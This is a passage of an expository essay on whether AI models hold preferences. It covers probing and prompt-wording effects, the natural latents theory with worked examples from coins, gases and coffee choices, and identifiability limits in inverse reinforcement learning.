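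If Young is right, a probe could find human values in a model that doesn't act on them, just as a historian can know what a medieval monk would have preferred without sharing his preferences. On a functionalist account, the model's own preferences are whatever drives its output, which in Young's example is closer to the writing direction than to the value direction. A probe that predicts a model's choices from its activations might have found either direction. To tell which, researchers could do to the model what the surgeon did to Franz, strengthening the direction that the probe found while the model reads about tea. They could then check whether the model chooses tea more often, names a higher price for it and rates it more highly.

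### When the wording changes

Models' preferences also depend on how people ask. In 2025, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell tested whether models have stable cultural values. The models' answers changed a good deal with the format of the question, and a model's agreement with a culture on some issues did not predict its agreement on others. Zhuojun Gu and colleagues compared models' stated principles with the principles that seemed to guide their choices in concrete situations. The two often differed, and a small change in the prompt could reverse a choice.

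Small effects of wording matter more when researchers convert choices into exchange rates. Mazeika and colleagues used the utilities they fitted to estimate how many lives in one country a model would trade for a life in another. Suppose a model is indifferent between two countries but has to name one, and something in the wording makes it pick country A 60 percent of the time. With the variances above, this looks like a utility gap of 0.25. If the fitted utility of saving $N$ lives is $0.25 \ln N$ plus a constant for each country, one life in country A appears to be worth almost three in country B.

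As with preference reversals, a behaviorist has to pick one format or accept a different ranking for each. The construction account fits these results more easily, but only in its weak form, in which the model combines fixed knowledge and learned tendencies afresh for each prompt. Answers to separate prompts would then fit one ordering, but still shift with the wording when the options were close. If nothing in the model ranked the outcomes before the question, the answers should not fit one ordering as well as they did.

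## When are two different minds bound to share a concept?

A person and a language model could both predict that Franz will order a cappuccino even if nothing inside the model resembles a human liking for coffee. More generally, two theories can make exactly the same predictions and have completely different inner workings, a problem the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. Yet minds do seem to share many concepts. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which suggests that they already had a short list of likely meanings. Separately trained neural networks also tend to develop similar internal representations. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) asked what would guarantee this kind of agreement.

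They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who could be people or machines. Both model the same two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and assign the same probability to every combination of values. Each also has a hidden variable, $\Lambda_A$ for Alice and $\Lambda_B$ for Bob, that explains why the two parts are correlated. When can Alice be certain that her variable is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew his value could work out hers? She doesn't know which variable Bob uses, so the guarantee has to hold for every variable he might use.

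### Mediation and redundancy

Suppose a gas in a closed container has settled to an even temperature. Let $X_1$ be the exact state of a chunk of gas on the left, down to the position and speed of every molecule, and let $X_2$ be the state of a chunk on the right. Someone who doesn't know the temperature can learn about one chunk from the other, because fast molecules on the left make fast molecules on the right more likely. Once she knows the temperature, the left chunk is no further help. The temperature accounts for the whole connection between the chunks. This is mediation, and a variable that satisfies it is a mediator:

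$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

Real variables usually satisfy this only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell allow an error $\epsilon$:

$$D_{KL}\big(P(\Lambda, X_1, X_2)\,\|\,P(\Lambda)P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)\big) \le \epsilon$$

$D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it equals the average number of bits of information that one chunk still carries about the other once the temperature is known.

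The second condition is redundancy. Each observable must be enough by itself to determine the latent variable, so there are functions with $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$. The approximate version is

$$H(\Lambda \mid X_i) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every } i,$$

where $H$ is the entropy, the uncertainty in bits that remains about $\Lambda$ after someone has seen $X_i$. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. The temperature of the gas is redundant because anyone can estimate it very precisely from either chunk.

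A latent variable that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent. The table shows why the conditions are separate. All of its answers hold approximately.

| Hidden variable | Mediates? | Redundant? |
|---|---|---|
| The temperature | Yes | Yes |
| Whether the temperature is above 20 °C | No | Yes |
| The temperature, plus the position of one molecule on the left | Yes | No |

If we know only that the gas is above 20 °C, fast molecules on the left are still evidence of fast ones on the right, so mediation fails. If the variable includes the position of one molecule on the left, nobody can work out all of it from the right, so redundancy fails. Factor models in psychology assume mediation but not redundancy, since a single test score rarely determines the factor.

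### A mediator determines every redundant variable

The main theorem links any mediator $M$ to any redundant variable $R$ over the same observables: $R$ must be a function of $M$. Wentworth and Lorell prove it with diagrams that also keep track of the errors. The exact case needs only a few steps:

1. Since $R$ is redundant, $R = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$.
2. Take any value $m$ of the mediator. Given $m$, the observables $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too.
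3. Suppose that, given $m$, $R$ has the value $r$ with probability $p$. The chance that $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ both equal $r$ is $p$, because they are the same variable. It is also $p \times p$, because they are independent.
4. The equation $p = p^2$ holds only when $p$ is 0 or 1. So for each value of $M$, there is just one value that $R$ can have.

With errors, the uncertainties add up:

$$H(R \mid M) \le \epsilon_{med} + 2\,\epsilon_{red}$$

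So if $M$ is nearly a mediator and $R$ is nearly redundant, someone who knows $M$ will have little doubt about $R$.

### Why only natural latents come with a guarantee

If Alice's variable is a natural latent, Bob's variable is guaranteed to determine it, because hers is redundant and his is a mediator by assumption.

Alice can get the guarantee only if her variable is redundant, meaning that either chunk alone determines it. Suppose Bob has an odd model in which the hidden variable is $X_1$, the complete state of the left chunk. This counts as a mediator, because someone who knows everything about the left chunk can learn nothing more about it from the right one. If Alice's guarantee covers this Bob, then $X_1$ alone must determine her variable. Bob could equally have used $X_2$, so $X_2$ alone must determine it as well.

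This argument assumes that Alice's variable is itself a mediator. Without that assumption, her variable could be a constant, which is a function of any variable but explains nothing.

A natural latent is therefore the smallest mediator, since every other mediator contains all of its information. It is also the largest redundant variable. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents over the same observables, each latent is a function of the other, so they can translate in both directions.

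However, although the odd Bob could calculate the temperature from his list of molecules, he may never have done so and may have no word for it. The theorem guarantees only that the information is somewhere in his model, which is less than sharing a concept in the ordinary sense. Wentworth and Lorell give two plausible but unproven reasons to expect that many minds will use natural latents directly. A mind that can pass on only a little information while predicting one thing from another will tend to keep the smallest mediator, and a mind that can't rely on any single input will tend to track what is redundant.

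*Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes the conditions as a way to connect the internals of a neural network with those of a person's model, since whether one agent's hidden variables meet them has consequences for the other's. People would still have to find out which of their words refer to natural latents, and over which parts of the world.

### Two batches of a thousand flips

Wentworth and Lorell give a numerical example. Carol has a coin with an unknown bias, which she thinks is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is whichever of heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips.

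The bias is an exact mediator between the two batches, because once Carol knows it, the flips in one batch don't help her predict the other. The median is approximately redundant. If the coin lands heads 70 percent of the time, both batches will almost certainly have more heads than tails, so the medians will match. The medians will often differ only if the bias is very close to one half.

The redundancy error depends on how uncertain the first median is to someone who has seen only the second batch. This uncertainty averages about 0.058 bits, and a rough check gives nearly the same number. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in doubt mainly when the bias is within 0.03 of one half. This happens with probability about 0.06, and the uncertainty is then roughly one bit, which gives an average of about 0.06 bits.

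By the theorem, someone who knows the bias can be uncertain about the median by at most $0 + 2 \times 0.058$, or about 0.12 bits. Wentworth and Lorell leave it as an exercise to halve this bound, which is possible because the first batch determines its own median exactly. The actual uncertainty, calculated directly, is about 0.04 bits, so the bound is correct but loose.

The median is not a natural latent. Even if Carol knows that both batches had more heads than tails, learning that the first had 900 heads should lead her to expect about 900 in the second.

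### Why batches matter

A single flip gives little information about a coin's bias. If Carol starts with no idea of the bias and sees one head, her estimate moves only from 1/2 to 2/3. The bias is a perfect mediator between single flips, but it is far from redundant over them. If Carol instead compares two batches of 500 or 1,000 flips each, either batch gives her roughly the same estimate.

We could instead use a weaker form of redundancy, in which leaving out any one of 1,000 flips barely changes the estimate. But the error bound Wentworth and Lorell prove for this version grows with the number of observables, so it is much worse than the bound for two big batches. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* points out that two or three batches are also enough to show that two agents' latents match. Batching works only if what we are estimating stays the same across batches. If someone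 swapped the coin halfway through, more flips would not make its bias redundant.

### When there is no natural latent

Many pairs of observables have no natural latent. An exact natural latent exists only if both redundancy and mediation hold. Redundancy requires that $f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ with certainty, which is a deterministic constraint between the observables. Mediation requires the observables to be independent once we know this common value.

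Suppose a dealer tosses a coin and then draws one card from each of two decks, both red if the coin lands heads and both black if it lands tails. Either card determines the color, and given the color, the cards are independent, so the color is an exact natural latent. Now suppose that 1 percent of the time the dealer ignores the coin and draws the second card from the full deck. Any red card can then be paired with a black one, so only a constant function of the first card is certain to match a function of the second. There is no longer an exact natural latent, although the cards still share 0.955 bits of information, down from one bit.

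*Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) connects this to older work in information theory. Peter Gács and János Körner measured the information that two observers can each extract with certainty from their own data. Aaron Wyner measured the information in the simplest exact mediator. Two variables' mutual information, the amount they share statistically, is never less than the first measure or more than the second. The figures below are in bits.

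| | Colors always match | Colors differ 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| What each card determines with certainty | 1 | 0 |
| Mutual information | 1 | 0.531 |
| Simplest exact mediator | 1 | 0.873 |

An exact natural latent exists only when all three numbers are equal. That almost never happens with noisy data, so in practice the theory depends on its approximate versions.

### How good can an approximation be?

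*Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) derives a rule that limits how small the errors can be. It measures redundancy error by how much more one observable would teach us about the latent after we have seen the other, $I(\Lambda; X_2 \mid X_1)$. This is never larger than Wentworth and Lorell's measure, so a lower limit on it applies to theirs as well. For any latent and any two observables,

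$$I(\Lambda; X_2 \mid X_1) + I(\Lambda; X_1 \mid X_2) = I(\Lambda; X_1, X_2) - I(X_1; X_2) + I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda).$$

The last term, the mediation error, is zero for Carol's coin if $\Lambda$ is the bias. Her two batches together carry about 4.9 bits of information about the bias and share about 3.9 bits with each other, so the redundancy errors must add up to about one bit, or half a bit for each batch. More flips don't reduce these errors because, however long the first batch is, a second batch of the same length doubles the data and halves the variance of Carol's estimate, which adds half a bit of information about the bias.

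The same limit appears for two observables with a joint normal distribution. As their correlation approaches 1, the redundancy error of the best exact mediator rises toward half a bit, and it falls to zero only if the observables are identical. Allowing some mediation error helps, but the larger of the two errors still can't go below about a fifth of a bit when the correlation is close to 1. Half a bit is a small part of the 4.9 bits in Carol's case. But if two observables share only a fraction of a bit, errors of this size could be as large as the information they share.

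In the definition above, each observable determines the latent. A *stochastic* natural latent meets a weaker condition, that once we know one observable, the other adds nothing about the latent. Stochastic latents are easier to find in data, but the guarantee of translation is cleaner for deterministic ones. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) offered a proof that whenever an approximate stochastic latent exists, a comparably good deterministic one does too, but one step was invalid. A new, computer-checked proof followed in August 2026. It initially guaranteed only that the deterministic errors are at most 1,771 times the stochastic ones. Others soon brought the factor below 100, but even that bound is useful only when the stochastic errors are around a hundredth of a bit or less.

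### When the predictions don't quite match

The theorems also assume that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$. Real agents never do, and a person and an AI system certainly don't. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows by example that two agents' natural latents can be far apart even when their predictions are close.

A cable carries a random message of a million bits. The output is a copy of the input if the cable works and unrelated noise if it is broken. Alice is almost certain that it works, giving only a probability of $2^{-50}$ that it is broken. Bob is just as certain that it is broken. By the usual measure, the divergence, their predictions are only about 50 bits apart. But Alice's natural latent is the million-bit message, while Bob's is empty, because for him the input and output have nothing in common. Both latents have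 errors of only about a billionth of a bit, so better approximations would not remove this difference.

It is debatable whether this is a defect. Fifty bits is small next to a million, but it is enough to move someone from near certainty that the cable works to near certainty that it doesn't. In the comments on the post, one reader compared the case to a short paper with a decisive experiment, which can reasonably change how neuroscientists divide up the brain. Another suggested that a realistic agent would have a separate latent for each of the two hypotheses. This would help with the cable, because Alice and Bob agree about what happens if it works and if it doesn't, and disagree only about whether it works.

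The post proposes a repair called resampling, which builds a latent by drawing each observable afresh from its distribution given the others. In the cable example, Alice's and Bob's resampled latents still differ by about a million bits in how much information they contain, but by only about 100 bits, on average, in what any given value of the latent implies about the input and output. A later addition to the post proves a general bound of this kind for any two sets of predictions. The bound loosens as the number of observables grows, which is another reason to work with a few large batches.

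## Which notions of preference meet the conditions for a natural latent?

If Franz's preference is a natural latent, any mind that can fully explain how his choices are connected has the information to work it out, however unlike a human mind it is. A mentalist might argue that only her kind of preference could be a natural latent. On her account, one state of mind lies behind all of Franz's choices, so each choice carries information about it, while a behaviorist's preference is only a summary of the choices. Wentworth and Lorell don't apply their conditions to preferences in *Natural Latents*, so we have to test this argument from the definitions.

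### Summaries that fail and summaries that pass

Suppose someone tosses two fair coins and counts the heads. The count is a mere summary of the tosses. It isn't redundant, because a person who has seen only one coin still faces two equally likely counts, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. It doesn't mediate between the coins either. The coins are independent, but if we learn that there was exactly one head, which happens half the time, seeing one coin tells us the other. Knowing the count therefore creates an average dependence of 0.5 bits between them.

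Some summaries of choices also fail the conditions. A behaviorist who includes possible choices as well as actual ones credits Franz with an ordering of everything he could choose from. His choices among drinks don't reveal how he ranks flats, or the reverse, so neither set of choices determines the whole ordering. A mentalist who thinks Franz has a complete ranking in his head has the same problem.

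The mentalist's argument goes wrong because mediation and redundancy concern only the joint probabilities of a variable and some observables, not causes. Given the latent, the observables need to be independent only in each agent's own model, not in the world. This was the answer to a reader's question on the forum version of Wentworth and Lorell's paper.

Exact redundancy means that anyone can calculate the latent from either observable, so an exact natural latent is always equivalent to a summary of the observations. A mental state can qualify only if some summary of the observations would serve equally well as the latent.

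*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* gives an example similar to Carol's coin, in which the bias of a die, to reasonable precision, is a natural latent over two batches of 1,000 rolls. We can treat Franz's orders of cappuccino, tea and water like rolls of a die. If his habits are stable, a behaviorist can define his preference as the proportions in which he orders the three drinks, and anyone could estimate them from any large batch of his orders. A mentalist will say that a liking in Franz's mind fixes the proportions, but her variable carries the same information as the behaviorist's, because two natural latents over the same observables determine each other.

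She might then ask why this year's orders match last year's. The match would be a strange coincidence without a lasting cause, so she has good reason to believe in one, but it need not be a preference. Suppose Franz pays each morning without looking up, and the barista repeats the previous day's drink. The barista's usual drink for him then satisfies both conditions exactly, and his purchases would be the same even if he preferred tea.

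### Noisy states

A preference can be a real mental state that causes a person's choices and still not be a natural latent. Suppose half the people in a city prefer cappuccino to tea, half prefer tea to cappuccino, and everyone absent-mindedly orders the wrong drink 20 percent of the time. If these slips are independent, a person's preference exactly mediates between any two of her orders. But it is far from redundant over them, because inferring her preference from a single order has a one-in-five chance of being wrong. That order reduces our uncertainty about her preference only from 1 bit to 0.72 bits.

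Larger batches solve this problem. If we infer her preference from the majority of 25 orders, we will be wrong about 4 times in 10,000, which leaves less than 0.005 bits of uncertainty. So her state of mind, which failed the test with single orders, is very nearly a natural latent over two batches of 25. This works only if her preference lasts through both batches and her slips don't tend to happen together.

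This example also has only two kinds of people. Suppose instead that people vary evenly from those who never order cappuccino to those who always do. This is the case of Carol's coin, with cappuccino for heads, and a person's *ranking* of the two drinks is like the median. Two batches of 1,000 orders from one person share about 3.9 bits of information. Her ranking accounts for less than one bit, so about 3 bits remain unexplained. How often she orders cappuccino explains all the shared information, but that frequency is not a ranking. On the Boltzmann model, it depends on the utility gap multiplied by $\beta$, so it combines how strong her preference is with how reliably she acts on it. A ranking is a good natural latent only if people fall into clearly separate groups.

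Sometimes only a coarse version of a state qualifies as a natural latent. In an example from a reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, the temperature in a bathroom determines whether the mirror is foggy and whether you have goose pimples. You can't work out the exact temperature from either sign. But if the mirror fogs over at the same temperature at which your goose pimples disappear, you can tell from either one whether the bathroom is above or below that temperature. Another reader pointed out that the example works only if the two signs divide up the temperatures in roughly the same way.

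The computer-checked proof of August 2026 shows that such coarse versions exist. Numerical tests in *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic* (2026) suggest that the coarse versions' errors are at most about twice those of the original variable, well below the bound proved so far.

Franz's choices and the prices he names might depend on different thresholds in how much he likes coffee over tea. Suppose this liking ranges from 0 to 10. If he chooses coffee and prices it higher than tea whenever his liking is above 5, his choices and prices reveal the same yes-or-no preference. If he chooses coffee when it is above 4 but prices it higher only when it is above 6, then at 5 he will choose coffee but put a higher price on tea.

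### Preference and belief together

People's choices depend on their beliefs as well as their preferences, so a belief that affects two of a person's choices can also connect them. Suppose half the people in an office want more caffeine and half want less. Independently of this, half believe that tea has less caffeine than cappuccino and half believe the opposite. Each person chooses between the two drinks at a café in the morning and at a machine in the afternoon, always picking the one they think has the caffeine level they want. Each person then gets the same drink both times.

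If we know only that Franz wants less caffeine, he is equally likely to have either drink in the morning. But once we know his morning drink, we know exactly what he has in the afternoon, so his preference explains none of the connection between the two. The table compares three candidates for a natural latent over the two purchases.

| Candidate | Connection left unexplained | Uncertainty after seeing one purchase |
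|---|---|---|
| Whether he wants more or less caffeine | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| What he wants, together with what he believes | 0 | 1 bit |
| Which drink he goes for | 0 | 0 |

Adding Franz's belief gives us a mediator, but he could buy a cappuccino because he wants less caffeine and wrongly thinks tea has more, or because he wants more caffeine and rightly thinks tea has less. The exact natural latent is which drink he chooses, given what he believes. This is close to what Clarke says economists mean by a preference. The two conditions therefore support the behaviorist account here, at least if we see only purchases.

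The result changes if Franz also tells us truthfully, each time he buys a drink, which one he thinks has less caffeine. Either occasion then reveals both his belief and his preference, so together they are an exact natural latent. His preference alone is redundant but still doesn't mediate between the occasions, because his belief also connects them.

Redundancy is enough for some purposes. Any mediator determines every redundant variable, so a machine that fully explained the connection between the two occasions would have the information to work out Franz's preference, however it divided his mind into variables. A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's forum post suggested that people could in principle use this to learn about something they care about from an AI system's hidden variables, without making the observations themselves, but added that people often care about things that ordinary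 observations don't come close to determining.

### Choosing against pricing

Preference reversals are a harder test. Suppose each person in a large group chooses between a P bet and a dollar bet and puts a price on both, with these invented results:

| | Prices the P bet higher | Prices the dollar bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the P bet | 28% | 42% |
| Chooses the dollar bet | 3% | 27% |

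These figures resemble those from the real experiments. Of the people who choose the P bet, 60 percent put a higher price on the dollar bet, and of those who choose the dollar bet, 10 percent put a higher price on the P bet.

How much does someone's price tell us about her choice? Since 70 percent of people choose the P bet, we start with about 0.88 bits of uncertainty. Of the 31 percent who price the P bet higher, 28 in 31 choose it, which leaves 0.46 bits. Of the 69 percent who price the dollar bet higher, 42 in 69 still choose the P bet, which leaves 0.97 bits. The average is

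$$0.31 \times 0.46 + 0.69 \times 0.97 \approx 0.81.$$

So learning someone's price reduces our uncertainty about her choice only from 0.88 to 0.81 bits.

If a behaviorist defines a person's preference as her choice, it meets the mediation condition, because once we know her choice, we can learn nothing more about it from her price. It fails the redundancy condition, because someone who knows only her price still has 0.81 bits of uncertainty about her choice. Defining preference as her price also fails redundancy, since someone who knows only her choice has 0.82 bits of uncertainty about her price. A mentalist could instead define preference as a true ranking that lies behind both answers, but either answer could nearly determine this ranking, and the ranking could explain the link between them, only if the two answers agreed far more often than they do.

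A constant would leave only 0.07 bits unexplained and wouldn't depend on the prices or the choices, so it comes close to meeting both conditions. It does so only because a person's choice and price are so weakly related, and a small error means little when there is so little to explain.

### What survives

Strong preferences meet the conditions if they differ from person to person. Suppose half the people in a city much prefer coffee and the other half much prefer tea, and that a person's choice and the price they give each indicate the wrong drink only 1 percent of the time. Either one alone then leaves just 0.08 bits of uncertainty about which drink the person prefers, and the preference accounts for all the correlation between the choice and the price.

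If everyone shares a strong preference, the only natural latent over people is a constant. For example, if everybody would rather have a 35-in-36 chance of 16 dollars than the same chance of 4 dollars, a person's answer tells us nothing new about her. We could instead vary the options, by drawing pairs of bets at random and labeling them left and right. People's choices and prices would then usually agree about which bet is better, even though everyone has the same taste. Similarly, if we study one person over many days, a preference that never changes is a constant, and what varies might be her mood or how many cups she has already had.

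Giving up a single ranking might also help. The American student who chose the P bet three times also put a higher price on the dollar bet three times. If each batch of observations includes both choices and prices, either batch could reveal that he ranks the bets one way when choosing and the other way when pricing. This pair of rankings could then be an approximate natural latent, although neither ranking would apply to both choosing and pricing.

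A defender of the weak form of the construction account might welcome this result. Under the strong form, the student would have nothing lasting for the batches to reveal.

However, memory can also produce a natural latent from an arbitrary first answer. Suppose a student in the wine experiment settles on a high price because of her digits, then answers the next ten questions consistently with it. Any few of those answers might reveal her price level, and that level might explain why they agree. It would then be a natural latent over her answers that afternoon, but perhaps not over answers from another month. So meeting the conditions over one set of observations doesn't show that the preference existed before anyone asked.

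Broader values are a more promising candidate, because many different answers might reveal them. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* (2026) suggests that a small number of dimensions capture most of the variation in people's preferences. If ten underlying values largely determined a person's answers to 1,000 questions, a few hundred answers would probably reveal all ten, and so would a few hundred others. If each answer reflected a separate taste, two batches of different questions would reveal no tastes in common. If the number of dimensions is small, predictions should improve less and less as researchers add pairwise comparisons, and the post proposes testing whether they do.

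The data on risk preference allow a rough version of this test. If the average correlations in Bagaïni and colleagues' pooled data held for every pair of measures, we could predict how well two batches of ten would agree:

| Two batches of ten measures | Correlation | Information they share |
|---|---|---|
| Both questionnaires | 0.87 | 1.04 bits |
| Questionnaires and choice tasks | at most 0.28 | at most 0.06 bits |

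The last column assumes normally distributed scores. Batches of questionnaires seem to share something substantial, which might be a broad attitude to risk or only the way people describe themselves. Adding more measures barely raises the correlation between questionnaires and behavioral measures, which would reach only about 0.35 even with infinitely many of each. Averaging removes errors peculiar to one measure, but not the difference between asking people about risk and watching them take it.

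### The things people value, and their values

Wentworth has put the probability at 85 percent or more that the things people value, such as food or liberty, are concepts that many kinds of mind would arrive at. He treats whether human *values* are such a concept as a separate question, and is undecided on it, partly because values can differ so much between cultures. The answers might differ because people can share concepts without sharing preferences. Two people who disagree about whether coffee is better than tea must both have the concepts of coffee and tea, but neither needs to share the other's ranking.

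It is also unclear what "human values" refers to. *The Ambiguity of Human Values Is a Feature Not a Bug* (2025) defends the phrase as deliberately noncommittal, because it lets people discuss other parts of the alignment problem without first agreeing on a target. But we can test whether something is a natural latent only after specifying the variable and the observables, so the phrase is too vague to test.

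In *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (2025), Wentworth distinguishes a person's values from what people usually call good. He suggests that we can measure a person's values by the "yumminess" she feels when she imagines something. He thinks goodness is also coherent but doesn't match people's actual values very well. If he is right, goodness may be a better candidate than values for a natural latent over what people write, since many books and conversations repeat the same ideas about it. A language model trained on text might then learn our concept of goodness but little about what Franz wants.

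In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth and Lorell give a more definite account of values. They propose that our brains treat reward signals, roughly the good and bad reactions we have to things, as evidence about our own values. Someone who thought she wanted power might feel queasy about stepping on others to get it and conclude, without any change in her values, that she had been wrong about how much she valued it.

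To explain what these beliefs are about, Wentworth and Lorell imagine a television showing a strange computer-generated object that exists nowhere else. Viewers can still predict that a shiny spot on the object will be there later, and they can discover a scratch they had missed. The object is "a thing" because the images are much easier to describe as views of one object than separately. Similarly, a person's values are a thing to the extent that her reward signals can be compactly described as coming from one consistent valuation. Whether the signals can be described this way is an empirical question, and Wentworth and Lorell accept that if they can't, a skeptic would be right.

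This position is unusual in the dispute between behaviorists and mentalists. Like a behaviorist's preferences, values on this account are a pattern in signals rather than a further object behind them. But the signals are rewards inside the person, not her choices. When a reader took the post to mean that values are after-the-fact descriptions of behavior, the authors replied that values summarize rewards and play a part in decisions.

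Readers raised several other objections:

- Rats dislike very salty water until they are short of salt, and then they like it. One reader thought it more insightful to say that the rats always value keeping their bodies in balance than that their values changed. Wentworth and Lorell replied that the right description is whichever summarizes the rewards better. So the answer may depend on how much of a rat's life we look at.
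- A child whose friends admire hard work may come to feel good about doing her duty, whereas with different parents she might have come to enjoy puzzles. The reader wasn't sure that a person would endorse values she had picked up this way. Her later rewards could still fit one consistent valuation, so this is mainly an objection to treating whatever passes the test as what she should want.
- Wentworth and Lorell compare a drug rush to a television that turns half blue, which tells us something about the television and nothing about the object on the screen. A reader replied that some people sincerely say they like the drug. He thinks that whether a person treats the rush as false evidence depends on whether she likes the idea of herself taking the drug. If so, we need to know some of her values before we can decide which of her rewards are evidence.
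- Suppose someone's brain stops producing rewards, and she gets a device that lets her program them back in. She would probably use her existing values to decide what to program, which suggests that the values don't depend on the rewards. The authors compared this to restoring a wiped database from a temporary copy. The database is normally the authority on what users wrote, even if the copy is all that is left for a while.

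The reply about the database seems right about ordinary cases, but it also means that a person's values can temporarily depend on what she has stored rather than on her current rewards.

If this account is correct, a person's values might be a natural latent over different periods of her rewards, since each long period would reveal the same valuation. But only her brain receives those rewards. The theorems apply to minds that make the same predictions about the same observables, and a machine that learns about Franz observes his orders, the prices he names and what he says. His valuation would also have to be redundant in that evidence for the theorems to guarantee that the machine's model contains it.

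## Can preferences be recovered from behavior alone?

A machine that makes Franz's coffee can observe his behavior but not the rewards in his brain. Inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards from behavior. The learner starts with the states Franz can be in, the actions open to him in each state, the probability that an action takes him from one state to another, and his policy, meaning what he does in each state. It then looks for a reward function that would make this policy the best one.

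*Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) begins by characterizing all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. These always include the function that is zero everywhere, because if nothing matters to an agent, every action is equally good. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) points out that no single experiment can rule out a constant reward.

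Ng and Russell dealt with this by choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule excludes the zero reward, but Franz's behavior provides no evidence for a wide margin over a narrow one.

### Liking coffee or liking the walk

Suppose Franz can stay at his desk, which is worth 4 to him, or walk out to the street, which is worth nothing in itself. From the street he can go into the café (worth 10) or the bakery (worth 6), and the episode ends there. He discounts each later step by a factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, so the café is worth 9 from his desk, and he goes out.

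We can change these rewards without changing what he does. We assign any number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to each state $s$, with zero for the end of the episode, and replace the reward $R$ for going from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$ with

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

This is called potential shaping. Franz gets a bonus for reaching a state and loses it when he leaves, so the bonuses cancel along any route. In the table, the street has a potential of 10 and every other state has 0.

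| Step | Coffee reward | Walk reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at the desk | 4 | 4 |
| Walk out to the street | 0 | 9 |
| Enter the café | 10 | 0 |
| Enter the bakery | 6 | −4 |

In both columns, the trip to the café is worth 9 and the trip to the bakery is worth 5.4. But in the last column, Franz goes out because he likes the walk, and he enters the café only because he dislikes the bakery.

In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell showed that potential-based shaping never changes which policies are optimal. This kind of shaping assigns a number to each state, then adds to the reward for each transition the next state's discounted number minus the current state's number. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change the optimal policies either. Any other change might, and we can't rule that out without knowing more about the environment.

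The difference matters when Franz's options change. Suppose the office installs a coffee machine. The learner has never seen Franz drink coffee at his desk, so it must reuse the value it gave to coffee at the café. With the coffee reward, it predicts that he will use the machine, since staying in is now worth 10 and going out is worth 9. With the walk reward, it predicts that he will keep going out.

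How much ambiguity remains depends on what the learner observes. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) works out the remaining ambiguity for several kinds of data, assuming an unlimited supply. Perfectly optimal behavior is among the least informative, because it only shows which actions are best. Boltzmann-rational behavior, in which people err more often when options are close in value, also shows how much better one action is than another. Even then, the learner can't detect shaping or changes to the reward that keep each action's average reward the same.

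For example, suppose Anna and Ben each serve at the café on half of all days, and Franz can't know in advance who will be there. A coffee might be worth 10 to him from either of them, or 20 from Anna and 0 from Ben. Either way, his trips would be the same. But if Ben took over the café, the two reward functions would predict different behavior. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the environment changes where actions lead, a learned reward can imply almost anything about those actions. Most of this ambiguity is harmless if the machine only has to find the best policy in the original environment.

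### Watching in more than one setting

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, found a formula for every reward that fits a noisy decision-maker's policy:

$$r(s,a) = \tfrac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is how often the person takes action $a$ in state $s$, $T$ gives the probability of each next state, and $\beta$ is again the person's reliability. The function $v$ is the value of being in a state, counting everything that follows. It can be any function, and each choice of $v$ gives one reward that fits the behavior.

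Behavior alone does not determine the rewards because there are more rewards than independent numbers to infer them from. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ rewards to find. The action frequencies in each state must add up to one, so behavior supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, which leaves $n$ degrees of freedom. Franz's behavior reveals the combined value of what an action gives him now and what it leads to, but not how much comes from each.

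A second discount rate can distinguish the two rewards. Suppose a colleague has the same rewards as Franz but is far less patient, with a discount factor of 0.3. With the coffee reward, the café is worth only 3 from her desk, so she stays. With the walk reward, she gets 9 as soon as she leaves, so she goes out. Cao and colleagues prove that two policies identify the reward up to a constant if they come from the same reward under sufficiently different discount rates or environments.

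The practical difficulty is knowing that the reward is the same. An experimenter can't check that Franz's colleague shares his tastes without already knowing both people's tastes. She could move Franz to another office instead, but then she has to assume the move doesn't change what he wants.

Results from 2025 and 2026 have not removed this ambiguity. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) concludes that rewards for actions can be identified only up to shaping, however rich the data. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for much more general sets of states and actions. In that setting, behavior also gives no information about rewards for things that never happen.

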